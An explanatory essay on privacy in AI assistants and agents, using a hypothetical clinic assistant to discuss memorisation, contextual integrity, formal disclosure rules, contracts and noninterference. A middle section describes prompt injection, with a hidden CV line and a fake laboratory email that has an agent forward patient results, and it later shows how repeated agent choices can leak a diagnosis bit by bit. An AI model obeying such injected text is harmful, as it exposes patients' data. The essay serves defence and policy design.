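# Declaring, enforcing and limiting what an AI system reveals

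## How an AI system comes to reveal information

Disclosure by an AI system is any event that lets a recipient learn something about protected information, whether by quotation, paraphrase or inference. A chatbot that recites a stranger's phone number from a web page in its training data makes a disclosure. So does an office assistant that mentions one employee's salary in an email to another. Some disclosures are necessary. For example, an assistant that checks a traveller in for a flight has to give the airline a date of birth. People usually call a disclosure a leak when the information reaches someone who shouldn't have it, or reaches the right person for the wrong purpose.

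The companies that run AI systems, and the people whose data passes through those systems, have good reason to want an advance statement of what a system may reveal, to whom and on what conditions. Whether anyone can keep to such a statement depends on where the information is stored and how it gets out.

### Weights and context

A current AI assistant is built around a language model, a program that takes in text and returns a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing*, a widely used textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the text is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. Software picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, repeating this until the answer is complete.

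In the notation of *Memorization in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2025), the probability that a model gives to a text of n tokens is a product of such steps:

$$\Pr(x_1, \ldots, x_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} f_\theta(x_i \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{i-1})$$

Here $x_i$ is the token at position i, and $f_\theta$ is the probability the network assigns to it given all the earlier tokens. A secret can be in only two parts of the formula. One is the context, which is the text to the right of the bar. The other is the weights, θ, which are the numbers inside the network that determine how it turns a context into probabilities.

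Training sets the weights. The training software runs the model on a stretch of text, compares its prediction with the token that came next, and adjusts the weights to make the right token slightly more likely. The first and largest round, pretraining, uses billions of tokens, mostly from the web. Later rounds, such as fine-tuning for a particular job, use smaller collections. The weights mostly encode general knowledge, such as grammar and common facts, but they can also encode particular passages, which researchers call memorisation. Some of those passages contain private information. As Jurafsky and Martin note, large web collections contain phone numbers and email addresses, and filters don't catch them all.

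Running the model after training does not change its weights. It changes only the context, which is all the input available to the model when it answers: the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt), the conversation so far, and any documents, stored memories or search results that the software has added. The conversation no longer affects the model once it ends.

What a user types as context may later end up in a model's weights, because providers store conversations and may train on them. *Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* (Mireshghallah and Li, 2025) describes how Anthropic moved in September 2025 to training on consumer chats unless the user opts out. OpenAI already had a similar default for its free and Plus users, and its terms allowed it to train on a whole conversation if the user clicked the thumbs-up button, even after opting out.

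A model can also combine information from its context and its weights. Suppose a document in the context lists metformin among a patient's drugs. The weights contain the general knowledge that doctors prescribe metformin for type 2 diabetes, so the answer can name that diagnosis even if it isn't in the document.

### A clinic assistant and its loop

A hypothetical clinic runs an assistant of this kind. It fine-tuned an existing model on ten years of old clinic notes so that the assistant's drafts would follow the doctors' style and abbreviations. The assistant can look up current patient records, read the clinic's inbox and send email, mostly to book appointments. Doctors and receptionists chat with it, while patients and outside specialists reach it by email. The model's weights may therefore hold traces of the old notes, while the current records enter through the context. The example is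 realistic. *Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026), a survey of privacy in systems that work with data, includes a clinical agent that reads patient records among its first examples.

An agent is a model run in a loop with software tools that it can call. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes the loop as a growing list of messages, each tagged as coming from the system prompt, the user, the model or a tool. Say a receptionist types, "Move Mrs Lindqvist's scan to next week and tell the imaging centre." The software sends the model the system prompt, a description of the available tools and this message. The model outputs either a reply in ordinary language or a structured request for a tool call. Here it outputs a request to look up Mrs Lindqvist's record. The software makes the call, appends the result to the list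 and runs the model again on the longer list. This time the model outputs a request to send an email, with the address and text filled in. The software sends the email, appends a confirmation and runs the model once more. The model outputs a short reply to the receptionist, and the loop stops.

The lookup may well have returned the whole record, including much that has nothing to do with a scan, and all of it stays in the context for the remaining steps. The model only produced text that named a tool and its arguments, and the surrounding software carried out the call. Costa and colleagues point out that the application is responsible for whether a requested call is executed, so the clinic can add a check there that doesn't depend on the model behaving well.

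### The routes out

A plain chatbot revealed information almost entirely through its replies, so an operator could rely on filtering them. Lahjouji and Colaco argue that agents remove this single point of control, because sensitive material travels through queries, tool arguments, stored memories and messages to other agents before the agent answers.

Tool arguments are the most important of these for the clinic, because the assistant's job is to send email. *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (Stanley, Verma and colleagues, 2026) notes that an email discloses its contents to the email provider as well as the recipient. A file saved to cloud storage goes to the storage company, and a web search reveals the search terms. Opening a link can also disclose data. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that a web address can carry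 private data after the site's name, which the site's owner can then read in the server's logs. This can happen through a request that loads an image in the background, even if the chat reply contains nothing sensitive.

Information saved in files or memories may be disclosed much later. If the assistant saves a note that Mrs Lindqvist prefers afternoon scans because of her infusions, that note may appear weeks later in the context of a conversation with somebody else. Information sent to systems outside the clinic can also resurface. Stanley and colleagues describe an agent that gives an airline a passport number at check-in, later fetches the booking confirmation, and forwards it to a friend with the passport number still in it.

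An AI system's operator can also expose information through its logs. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C (2025), a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, advises organisations to log enough to spot an attack, potentially including the model's full input and output and its tool use. This is sound security advice, but it means that every record the assistant looks up is also stored in the logs, which have their own readers and retention period. Mireshghallah and Li put exposures of stored chats in a separate category because the model plays no direct part in them. A more discreet model would not have helped in either of two cases from 2025. In January, security researchers found an open database belonging to the Chinese company DeepSeek with over a million lines of logs, including chat histories. In May, a US federal court ordered OpenAI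 to preserve consumer chats, including ones that users had deleted.

### Why the two sources need different protection

Material in the context arrives as separate items, and the clinic can handle each one individually. Before passing a record to the model, the clinic's software can check who is asking, remove the psychiatric notes, attach a label specifying who may read the rest, or fetch nothing. If a patient leaves and asks for deletion, the clinic deletes the record from its database and the assistant's memory, so the next conversation starts without it.

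Much of the work of limiting what a system reveals has to happen before a text enters the context, because once it is there, the model's whole output can depend on it. Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) stress in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* that this includes the length, formatting and style of an answer as well as its content. An instruction to keep something confidential adds text to the context but doesn't remove the secret from it.

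A model's weights don't preserve the access permissions of its training documents. Suppose a model is trained on clinic notes, each with a date, a patient and a list of staff who can open it. Training turns all the notes into small adjustments to the same set of numbers, and no number belongs to a particular note or carries its list of permitted readers. Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025), in *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control*, a position paper from Microsoft, write that fine-tuning on documents from several departments without access control "flattens internal data silos". An employee who could never open the personnel files can then question a model that learned from them. They argue that filtering the output doesn't restore the old permissions, because the filter can't tell whether an answer derives from a training document that this employee has no right to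 see.

The clinic can't easily remove the notes from the model either, because deleting a note from the archive doesn't change the weights. *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes restricted knowledge as so entangled with a model's general capabilities that separating them cleanly is impractical without a loss of performance. In Opinion 28/2024, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2024) took the view that models trained on personal data are not always anonymous, and it left national authorities to judge claims of anonymity case by case.

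How much this should worry the clinic depends on which training data is involved. Mireshghallah and Li think researchers have overrated the danger of verbatim leakage from pretraining, where any one document is a tiny part of the data. They make an exception for fine-tuning, which uses a small dataset, often repeats it several times, and comes late in training, so its effect on the weights is the most recent. Fine-tuning on ten years of one clinic's notes fits that description fairly well.

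The context holds the live record, word for word, when the system answers, and it is probably the more likely source of most day-to-day leaks. It is therefore not the safer place for a secret, but the clinic can still decide what goes into it.

### Mistakes, requests and injected instructions

Lahjouji and Colaco distinguish what a disclosure reveals from what triggers it, which the literature often conflates. The trigger matters for the clinic because different triggers require different remedies.

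An AI system sometimes reveals information by mistake, without any attack. For example, an assistant might pick the wrong Lindqvist from the address book, or copy a full medication list into an email that needed only a date. Costa and colleagues, who write mainly about attacks, note that models misread what a user wants and make unnecessary tool calls even when all the data they work on is trustworthy.

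Sometimes a person simply asks the system for information. A man writes that he is Mrs Lindqvist's husband and asks what the scan is for. A receptionist with access to the appointment book asks for a summary of someone's therapy notes, perhaps without realising that they are off limits. Both requests are explicit, and the difficulty is establishing who is asking and what that person is entitled to know.

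Prompt injection works differently. The instructions sit inside material that the agent reads in the course of its work, and whoever wrote them needs no access to the system at all. David C gives the example of a recruiter's tool that scores CVs, and a candidate who hides a line of text in his CV that tells the model to approve him. In the clinic it might be an email, apparently from a laboratory, with a paragraph asking the assistant to forward the latest results to a new address for verification. (Security writers also speak of direct prompt injection, when a user types such instructions into the chat. For present purposes that is a request from someone not entitled to the answer, and the term covers only the hidden kind.)

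The attack is possible because the software joins the clinic's instructions, the receptionist's message and the stranger's email into one string. Tags mark where each part came from, but the model processes them like the rest of the text, as tokens that influence its prediction of the next token. David C contrasts this with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by passing the text to the database through a channel whose contents are never run as commands. Language models have no such channel, and he thinks it quite possible that they will never have a complete fix.

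OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes an attack as needing both a source, which is a way to influence the agent, and a sink, which is an action that does harm in the wrong circumstances, such as sending data to a third party. Early attempts were blunt commands to ignore previous instructions. More recent ones resemble office email. OpenAI reproduces one that poses as a follow-up to a meeting and says the assistant has full authorisation to process employee profiles. Mireshghallah and Li, drawing on the programmer Simon Willison, say an agent is dangerous when it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. The clinic assistant has all three by design, and if it lost any one of them it could no longer book appointments by email from the patients' records.

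Checking identities would stop the person posing as the husband, but it does little against the one posing as the laboratory. When the injected paragraph takes effect, the agent is working for a genuine receptionist and has her permissions.

### Quotation, paraphrase and inference

Some disclosures are also harder to detect than others. If the assistant copies a line from Mrs Lindqvist's record into an email, a program that compares the email with the record will find it. If the assistant writes that she is "having some trouble with her kidneys", the program may miss the disclosure because the same information appears in new words. A model can paraphrase information stored in its weights as well as information in its context. Bhatt and colleagues stress that a fine-tuned model can reveal the substance of a restricted document without having memorised a sentence of it.

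An AI system reveals information by inference when the recipient can work out something the message doesn't state. Suppose Mrs Lindqvist asks the assistant to tell her employer when she is free, and it writes that she can't do Monday, Wednesday or Friday mornings for the foreseeable future. Anyone who has had a relative on dialysis may recognise this as a dialysis schedule. *InferPriv* (2026) deals with cues like this, which an assistant leaves in everyday messages and which can reveal a sensitive attribute. Lahjouji and Colaco use "inference" only for what a single response gives away, and "composition" for what someone learns by combining several responses that were each harmless.

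The mere fact that a person's data is present can be secret. Someone who could establish that notes on Mrs Lindqvist were used in the fine-tuning would know that she had been a patient, without seeing any of the notes. A filter that searches outgoing mail for the word "dialysis" would let the message to her employer through.

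## What a disclosure declaration has to state

A disclosure declaration, which is an advance statement of what a system may reveal, has to describe the whole transfer, including the sender and the recipient. The message about Mrs Lindqvist's mornings would have been harmless if the assistant had sent it to a driver who takes her to hospital three times a week and needs to know those mornings. No filter on wording can separate the two cases, because the words are identical.

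### The five parameters of contextual integrity

Researchers who write disclosure rules often start from contextual integrity, the theory that a flow of information is appropriate when it fits the norms of the setting it occurs in. Nissenbaum (2019) sets out the theory in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*. She developed it as an alternative to treating privacy as secrecy. When a patient describes symptoms to a doctor and the doctor sends a sample to a laboratory, neither flow violates the patient's privacy, because healthcare depends on both.

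A norm in this theory has five parameters: the subject (the person the information is about), the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the transmission principle (the condition attached to the transfer). Consent is the most familiar transmission principle. Others include confidentiality, a legal duty to report, and reciprocity, which a surveillance camera removes because the people it films can't see who is watching. In the dialysis message, the subject is Mrs Lindqvist, the sender is the assistant, the recipient is her employer, and the transmission principle is her request that the assistant say when she is free. The assistant mistook the type of information, treating a treatment schedule as ordinary availability.

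Nissenbaum holds that a norm is ambiguous until all five parameters have values. Survey experiments she ran with Kirsten Martin support this, because people interpreted incomplete descriptions differently. A promise to share health data "only with trusted partners" is ambiguous because it gives no condition for the sharing, and "trusted partner" isn't a role in healthcare. A declaration has to identify senders and recipients by role, since the same person may be a doctor at work and a neighbour at home.

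The theory favours established norms, but only as a starting presumption. Nissenbaum would test them against the interests of the people affected, wider ethical values and the purposes of the setting. For example, if patients fear that their doctors will repeat what they say, they may lie or stay away, which defeats the purpose of healthcare. The same test can also justify disclosure against a patient's wishes, as when a doctor reports a contagious disease to a health authority.

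### Norms as formulas

Barth, Datta and colleagues (2006), in *Privacy and Contextual Integrity*, wrote norms of this kind in temporal logic, which adds operators such as "at every time" and "at some earlier time" to ordinary logic. Their norms are positive or negative. A positive norm permits a transfer if some condition holds, and a negative norm permits it only if some condition holds. In slightly simplified notation, the overall requirement is:

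$$\mathbf{G}\;\forall p_1,p_2,q,m,t.\;\big(\mathrm{send}(p_1,p_2,m)\wedge\mathrm{contains}(m,q,t)\big)\rightarrow\Big(\bigvee_i N_i^{+}\Big)\wedge\Big(\bigwedge_j N_j^{-}\Big)$$

G means "at every time". Whenever a sender $p_1$ sends a recipient $p_2$ a message $m$ containing information of type $t$ about a subject $q$, at least one positive norm $N^+$ and every negative norm $N^-$ must hold. A single negative norm can therefore block a transfer that several positive norms allow.

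Four of the five parameters are variables in the formula. The transmission principle goes inside the individual norms, and that is where time matters. Datta, Blocki and colleagues, in *Understanding and Protecting Privacy*, give a simplified hospital policy as an example. The hospital may send health information to the patient's doctor for treatment, or to anyone if the patient has previously consented. With P for "at some earlier time", the condition on health information becomes:

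$$\big(\mathrm{doctorOf}(p_2,q)\wedge\mathrm{purpose}(m,\text{treatment})\big)\vee\mathbf{P}\,\mathrm{consents}(q,p_1,p_2,t)$$

A norm can also require a later action, such as telling a patient about a disclosure once she is well enough to hear it.

*Experiences in the Logical Specification of the HIPAA and GLBA Privacy Laws* (DeYoung, Garg and colleagues, 2010) extends this logic and uses it to write out the parts of two US laws that govern the transmission of information. The two laws have opposite defaults. In the paper's formalization, HIPAA, which covers health information, has 58 positive norms, 7 negative norms and 19 exceptions, and it forbids any disclosure that no positive norm permits. GLBA, which covers financial institutions, has 5 negative norms, 10 exceptions and no explicit positive norms, so it allows whatever it doesn't forbid. A declaration has to state its default, because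 the default decides the outcome in cases that nobody foresaw.

A program can use the formulas to check who sent a message and when, but DeYoung and colleagues left people to decide whether a free-text message contains a given type of information. Almost all the HIPAA clauses also depend on someone's purpose or belief. For instance, a hospital may report a death to the police if it suspects a crime.

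### How much detail

An information type can be too coarse to specify how much detail the assistant may reveal. For example, a declaration that lets the assistant tell a colleague the reason for Mrs Lindqvist's scan could allow it to say "a routine check" or "a check on her kidneys", or to share the full referral letter.

Srivastav, Pape and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Candour*, propose graduated disclosure, where a person's role determines how specific an answer may be. They built synthetic company records, each divided into eight layers from public facts to board decisions, with four roles from intern to executive. They also adapted clinical records, with six layers and three roles: administrative, clinical support and medical staff. The model sees the complete record and the asker's role, and has to answer at the right level for that role.

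They trained models by reinforcement learning, using other language models to score the answers. One score compared the sensitivity of an answer's content, its number of figures and its depth with a target profile for the role. A second score penalised each forbidden fact that the answer quoted, paraphrased or approximated. The profiles set minimums as well as maximums, so an executive's answer lost marks if it contained fewer than twelve figures.

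In the tests, any answer that revealed a fact above the person's level counted as a leak. On the company records, the model Qwen-2.5-14B leaked in 47% of cases when it only had the policy in its prompt, and in 6% after the training. A version that learned only whether to answer or refuse leaked in 61%, because it had no control over the wording once it decided to answer. After the training, interns got answers of about 98 words with almost no figures, while executives got answers of about 376 words with fourteen figures.

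On the clinical records, Qwen's leak rate fell from 58% to 10%, but Llama-3.1-8B still leaked in 38% of cases, compared with 45% with the prompt alone. I would be uneasy if a clinic treated any of these figures as a guarantee, but writing levels into the rules doesn't depend on this training method.

Their roles are also nested, so each one sees everything the role below it sees, plus more. A clinic's roles don't nest this way, because a billing clerk needs an insurance number that a surgeon has no use for, and the surgeon needs notes that the clerk shouldn't read. Training also fixes the policy, so changing the rules would mean retraining.

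### Inference, later use and expiry

Nissenbaum's article is mostly about information inferred from other information. Her best-known example is the retailer Target, which worked out from purchases which of its customers were pregnant. Companies tend to assume that if they hold shopping data legitimately, they may also use whatever they infer from it. She argues that the stricter norms could instead govern the source data, so that the rules for pregnancy would apply to the vitamins and toiletries that reveal it. For the clinic, this would mean treating three blocked mornings a week as health information. But nobody can list in advance everything that might reveal a diagnosis.

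The five parameters also describe a single transfer and don't cover what the recipient does with the information next. Anupam Datta has urged Nissenbaum to add a sixth parameter for use, and she writes that she is increasingly persuaded. DeYoung and colleagues found the same gap in HIPAA, which lets a hospital give information to a health authority to control a disease. They couldn't tell whether that purpose also limits how the authority can use the information later. Limiting later uses protects privacy better, but it can also block legitimate ones. If a doctor sends blood to a laboratory and forgets to list billing as a purpose, the laboratory can't bill for the test and may not do it.

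Forwarding caused a similar problem in GLBA. A company that receives data from a bank may pass it only to companies that the bank could lawfully have sent it to. But the clause as written covers only companies that got the data directly from a bank, so it does not restrict those that got it from another recipient.

Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *MNC*, attach these missing conditions to each message that one agent sends another. Their contract has six fields:

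$$c=(p,\,r,\,F,\,\ell,\,\phi,\,\mu)$$

The disclosure contract has fields for the purpose $p$, the recipient $r$, the permitted data fields $F$, the lifetime $\ell$, the places the message may go next $\phi$ (including logs), and whether anyone may save it to memory $\mu$, but none for the subject. Before sending anything, the software takes the possible messages generated by the application, discards those that break the contract or don't suffice for the task, and picks the one with the lowest estimated risk. A monitor outside the model then checks every later attempt to forward, log, store or retrieve the message. Anything derived from the message can have narrower permissions than the original but never wider ones. This rule would close the gap in GLBA.

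The main experiment ran 200 scenarios from MAGPIE, a test of agents that coordinate while holding private information, on each of three small open models. Five automated attackers tried to guess the private facts, first from the public result alone and then with the agents' internal messages as well. Seeing the messages raised the best attacker's accuracy by 33 percentage points when sharing was unrestricted, but by only 3.5 points when the agents used contracts. The agents also completed more tasks with contracts, 57% compared with 37%. A comparison system that sent only short receipts protected privacy equally well, so little of the privacy improvement is due to the contracts themselves.

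The contracts matter more after delivery. In a second test, Xu and colleagues kept the message text the same and tried forbidden uses, such as forwarding messages or retrieving them after expiry. Rewriting the text alone let through 99.9% of these attempts, because it has no way to stop them. The contracts let through 0.4%, and 99.6% of legitimate deliveries still arrived. An ordinary monitor without the selection step let through 0.8%.

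Sometimes no safe message contains enough information for the task. On 400 cases built to include this problem, contracts alone cut forbidden exposure from 58% to 4%, but task success fell from 87% to 68%. Letting a trusted program do the private part of the work brought success back up to 80%. A declaration should therefore state what the system does when the permitted answer isn't enough, such as refusing, asking a person or passing the work to a trusted component.

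All this holds only for what the monitor can observe. Once the clinic's assistant has emailed the imaging centre, the monitor can't enforce an expiry date on the message, so the clinic has to rely on the centre's staff to respect it.

### Why earlier policy languages fell short

The World Wide Web Consortium adopted the Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P), a format for machine-readable privacy policies, in 2002, long before AI assistants. Websites used it to publish what data they collected, why, who would receive it and how long they would keep it. A visitor's browser could then compare the policy with the visitor's preferences. P3P thus had fields for purpose and retention, which the five parameters lack. However, it described recipients in broad categories such as "unrelated third parties" and had few ways to express conditions about earlier or later events.

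P3P failed mostly because of how people used it. Internet Explorer used it more than any other major browser, chiefly to decide which cookies to block based on a short coded summary of each site's privacy policy. Sites therefore had an incentive to send codes that got their cookies accepted. In 2010 Lorrie Cranor's group at Carnegie Mellon found errors in about a third of the summaries it had collected from some 33,000 sites. Google instead sent a sentence stating that it was not a P3P policy. Internet Explorer ignored codes it didn't recognise, so it accepted Google's cookies.

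P3P did not check whether a site kept to its declaration. Some later languages deliberately omit this check too. In *A Practical Generic Privacy Language*, Becker, Malkis and Bussard describe their language as agnostic about whether services enforce their policies, so users have to trust the services to do so.

XACML, an access control standard from 2003, focuses on enforcement. Each rule specifies who may perform what action on what resource and under what conditions, and a program evaluates the rules at every request. The program returns permit, deny, not applicable or indeterminate, which distinguishes an explicit refusal from a case that no rule covers. Policy writers also choose how to resolve conflicts between rules, for example by having any denial override permits, and they can attach obligations such as writing a log entry.

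XACML is well suited to deciding whether a receptionist may open a file, but it is much less useful once a model has read the file and starts to summarise it. Barth and colleagues contrast their norms with P3P and role-based access control on similar grounds, because their norms cover whom the information is about and what people did before and afterwards.

### Declarations and records

A declaration covers kinds of disclosure and is written before any of them happen. A disclosure record logs one particular disclosure, with its exact contents, recipient and reason. The clinic might declare that the assistant may give imaging centres a patient's date of birth for bookings. The record would show that at 10:42 on 3 March the assistant sent Mrs Lindqvist's date of birth to a named centre to move her scan.

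The clinic needs both, partly because it can't check some rules when the disclosure happens. Datta and colleagues let each condition be true, false or unknown. Their program checks the logs against the policy and returns any part of the policy it can't yet decide. It can run again when more information arrives, and a human auditor judges matters such as purpose. The more recent CORDE is meant to let users check records of what a system disclosed.

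Keeping a log can also violate the declaration. The clinic could publish its rules on its website, but a log that records exact contents is as sensitive as the messages themselves. If a rule requires the clinic to delete a message after a week and the log keeps the full text for a year, the clinic breaks its own rule. Xu and colleagues avoid this by treating a log as another destination that needs permission.

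### Who writes the rules

In *Privacy Conductor* (Thornton, Pritom and colleagues, 2026), the rules come from a policy authority, which may be a person, a group or a law. The authority labels each document with the roles that may receive it, and keeps a list of which staff are responsible for which patients. When someone asks for a document, a program outside the model compares the label and the list with that person's role, and refuses unless every check passes, however the request is worded. Thornton and colleagues want accountable people to write the labels, since models did it unreliably. They also note that a law alone is rarely specific enough. HIPAA limits who may read clinical records, but it doesn't determine which nurse may read a particular patient's.

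Xu and colleagues have the application's developer define the contract, the possible messages and the test for whether a message suffices. The software then chooses a message at run time without asking anyone. This allows much finer control than a label on a whole document. But the "minimum necessary" message is only the least revealing one on the developer's list, and a developer who has never worked in a clinic may leave out the best option.

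A user can also build up the rules by deciding what to permit, as in Stanley and colleagues' GAAP system. This works well for a personal assistant, whose user is usually the person the data is about. At the clinic, however, the user is a receptionist, and her approval cannot replace Mrs Lindqvist's consent.

The clinic could combine all three. The law and the clinic's managers would set the outer limits, the developer would turn them into fields and checks, and patients could narrow the limits further. Xu and colleagues' rule for derived messages would suit this arrangement, since each later author could tighten the permissions but not widen them.

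### Five rules for the clinic assistant

A first attempt at the clinic's declaration might read as follows.

1. To arrange an appointment, the assistant may give another healthcare provider the patient's name, date of birth, phone number and available times. The clinic deletes its copy of the message after the appointment.
2. For treatment, it may give a clinician who is treating the patient any part of the record that bears on that treatment, in full detail.
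3. It may tell patients anything in their own records. It may tell a person whom the patient has named in writing the dates and places of appointments.
4. For invoicing, it may give the clinic's billing staff the date, procedure code and diagnosis code of a visit and the patient's insurance number, but no clinical notes. They may forward these only to the patient's insurer.
5. It may reveal therapy notes, or anything derived from them, only if the patient has authorised that disclosure beforehand.

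Rules 1 to 4 are positive norms and rule 5 is a negative one. Under Barth and colleagues' scheme, the assistant must refuse anything that none of the first four permits.

The man who says he is Mrs Lindqvist's husband asks what her scan is for. The assistant should refuse, because rule 3 lets it share only dates and places, even with someone she has named in writing. The rules don't specify how to refuse. Answering "I can't discuss the reason for Mrs Lindqvist's scan" confirms that she is a patient and is having a scan, which is too much if she never named him. If she did name him and he asks where her Monday appointment is, rule 3 permits the answer "the dialysis unit", which reveals the diagnosis the rule was supposed to protect.

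A billing clerk asks why an insurer has rejected an invoice. Rule 4 lets her see the diagnosis code, which can itself reveal the patient's illness. In ICD-10-CM, the US set of diagnosis codes, N18.6 means end-stage kidney disease. The ban on clinical notes therefore protects less than it seems to, though this may be unavoidable because insurers want the code. The rule also doesn't settle whether a summary counts as a note, so it's unclear whether the clerk can have a one-line explanation of the treatment. Rules 4 and 5 conflict if the invoice is for a therapy session and the diagnosis code comes from the therapist's notes. Rule 5 takes precedence under the scheme of Barth and colleagues, so the clinic can't bill for the session without the patient's authorisation. HIPAA avoids this by excluding session times and summaries of the diagnosis from its definition of psychotherapy notes, and the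 clinic could do the same.

The emergency doctor emails at two in the morning from a hospital across the city. Mrs Lindqvist is unconscious, and he needs her medication list and anything else that might explain her condition. Rule 2 lets the assistant share this if he is treating her, but the clinic has no record of him. A gate like the one Thornton and colleagues describe would block him unless somebody had listed him as responsible for her. But an attacker could send the same email, so the assistant can't take it on trust. The rules must include a quick way to verify him, such as a call from the clinic's on-call doctor to the hospital's main number.

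Suppose the call confirms who he is, and the therapy notes mention that she has been hoarding tablets. Rule 2 permits the disclosure, rule 5 forbids it, and she can't authorise anything. Rule 5 takes precedence again, but hardly anyone would want that result here. Letting permissions override denials would fix this case, but it would also open the therapy notes to every treating clinician even when there is no emergency. A narrow exception to rule 5 is better, like the one in HIPAA for disclosures that would avert a serious and imminent threat to someone's health or safety. The clinic's exception could allow the on-call doctor to release the relevant facts in such an emergency and require the clinic, once Mrs Lindqvist has recovered, to tell her what it disclosed.

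## What it means for a declaration to be kept

Rule 5 of the clinic's declaration protects therapy notes and anything derived from them. To check whether the assistant keeps that rule, the clinic needs a definition of "derived". An email that quotes the notes clearly counts, but it's less clear whether an email counts if something in the notes only made it shorter. Computer scientists have several definitions, which differ in how much an outsider may still learn.

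### Noninterference

The strictest common definition of a kept declaration is noninterference, which means that changing the secret changes nothing an unauthorised observer can see. *Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) introduced it as a way to specify security policies. The research institute SRI, whose computer scientists developed the theory, explains that one part of a system doesn't interfere with another if nothing the first part does can influence the outputs the second receives later.

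The formal test takes a sequence of actions and deletes the ones that must not affect a given user. In the notation of *Complexity and Unwinding for Intransitive Noninterference* (2013), a system is secure if, for every sequence of actions α and every user u,

$$\mathrm{obs}_u(s_0\cdot\alpha)=\mathrm{obs}_u(s_0\cdot\mathrm{purge}_u(\alpha))$$

Here $s_0\cdot\alpha$ is the state the system reaches from its starting state after the actions, $\mathrm{obs}_u$ is what u observes in that state, and $\mathrm{purge}_u(\alpha)$ is the sequence after the deletions. If a therapist writes a note, the billing clerk's screen must look as if the therapist had never written it.

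For an assistant that reads stored records, it is easier to vary the data than the actions. Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic, in *Enforcing Robust Declassification and Qualified Robustness*, give a version for programs. Slightly simplified, it is:

$$M_1=_L M_2\;\Rightarrow\;\mathrm{out}_L(c,M_1)=\mathrm{out}_L(c,M_2)$$

$M_1$ and $M_2$ are two possible contents of the computer's memory, and $=_L$ means that their public parts agree. When they do, everything an outsider can see of program c must be the same for both. Imagine two copies of the clinic that differ only in Mrs Lindqvist's therapy notes, which mention a divorce in one copy and are blank in the other. Given the same requests, the assistant must send the same emails in both. Because a language model's software picks tokens at random, a fair comparison must either use the same random numbers in both copies or require each possible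 email to have the same probability in both.

The result also depends on what the outsider can observe. Myers and colleagues leave out timing, so the assistant could still pass under their version even if it took longer to reply when the notes are long.

Noninterference covers quotation, paraphrase and inference alike, because it applies however the information gets out. But hardly any useful system satisfies it. Sabelfeld and Sands point out in *Declassification* that even a password check that rejects a guess reveals that the guess was wrong. For agents, Costa and colleagues conclude that noninterference would essentially forbid any tool call with publicly visible effects after a call that may have read confidential data. The clinic's assistant could look up Mrs Lindqvist's record, but it couldn't then email the imaging centre, even to say that she was running late.

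### Explicit secrecy

A more practical promise covers the data that a system copies or computes into its output, but not what an observer can learn from the system's choices. Schoepe, Balliu and colleagues name this property in *Explicit Secrecy* and illustrate it with a short program. The program sets a public variable to 1 if a secret number is zero and to 2 otherwise, then prints the variable. Anyone who reads the output knows whether the secret is zero, but the program still satisfies explicit secrecy because it didn't compute the 1 or the 2 from the secret.

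An assistant can do the same thing with email. Suppose whenever a patient's record mentions dialysis, the assistant emails a transport firm, "Please phone this patient about a regular booking", with the patient's name and number. It sends nothing about other patients. No medical text leaves the clinic, but a firm that knows how the clinic uses the message learns the diagnosis from receiving it.

To define the property, Schoepe and colleagues follow a single run, keep the steps that change or output data, and drop the tests that selected those steps. In Costa and colleagues' version for agents, the remaining steps form a function g, which is the combined effect of the tool calls on stored data. Explicit secrecy requires that

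$$d_1=_L d_2\;\Rightarrow\;g(d_1)=_L g(d_2)$$

for any two sets of data $d_1$ and $d_2$ with the same public part. In the transport example, g is "send this message", and it has the same visible effect whatever the medical record contains. Noninterference would instead compare the run with the one that a different record would have produced, in which the firm gets no email.

One choice between two actions reveals at most one bit, the answer to a single yes-or-no question, but repeated choices reveal more. If an attacker can make an agent open one of two harmless web pages depending on the record, seventeen visits can distinguish 131,072 diagnoses. Schoepe and colleagues warn that ignoring such choices is a particular weakness when the attacker controls the code, and a successful prompt injection gives an attacker similar control over an agent's decisions. Engineers accept this weakness because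 following copies of data is much easier than following every decision, and tools that follow copies have found vulnerabilities in many real systems. Costa and colleagues accept it for the same reason in their agent system, FIDES, which enforces explicit secrecy.

Explicit secrecy usually permits more than noninterference, but not always. Schoepe and colleagues describe a program that prints the secret if the secret is 0 and prints 0 otherwise. It always prints 0, so it satisfies noninterference, but it fails explicit secrecy because one branch copies the secret to the output. A clinic that enforced explicit secrecy would therefore sometimes block an email that reveals nothing.

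### Permitted releases

The first four rules of the clinic's declaration let some confidential information out, so the clinic needs a property that allows those releases and no others. Researchers call a deliberate, permitted release "declassification". Sabelfeld and Sands classify declassification policies by what the system releases, who controls the release, where in the system it happens, and when.

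They express "what" by grouping together the secrets that an observer must not be able to tell apart. If $m\sim n$ means that two secrets are in the same group, a system s keeps to the policy when

$$m\sim n\;\Rightarrow\;s(m)=s(n)$$

Putting every secret in one group gives noninterference again. A policy that lets a system reveal only whether a number is even has two groups, the even numbers and the odd ones. Under rule 1, two records are in the same group if they have the same patient name, date of birth, phone number and available times. The imaging centre must get the same email for both, even if the rest of the records differ.

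This definition considers only information and ignores wording, which can have odd results. Rule 4 lets billing staff see the code N18.6, so an email telling them "end-stage kidney disease" releases nothing extra under this definition. That seems right for a code that anybody can look up. But Sabelfeld and Sands show that the same reasoning applies to encryption. If a policy allows a program to release an encrypted secret, and each encrypted text corresponds to exactly one original, the program can also release the original and still pass, even though the recipient doesn't have the key.

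Specifying what a system may release isn't enough if an attacker can choose which part of the data it releases. Sabelfeld and Sands give the example of a shop that may log four digits of a customer's credit card number for each purchase. If an attacker can choose which digits are logged, four purchases reveal all sixteen. The "who" dimension addresses this by restricting control over the release, for example to the owner of the data.

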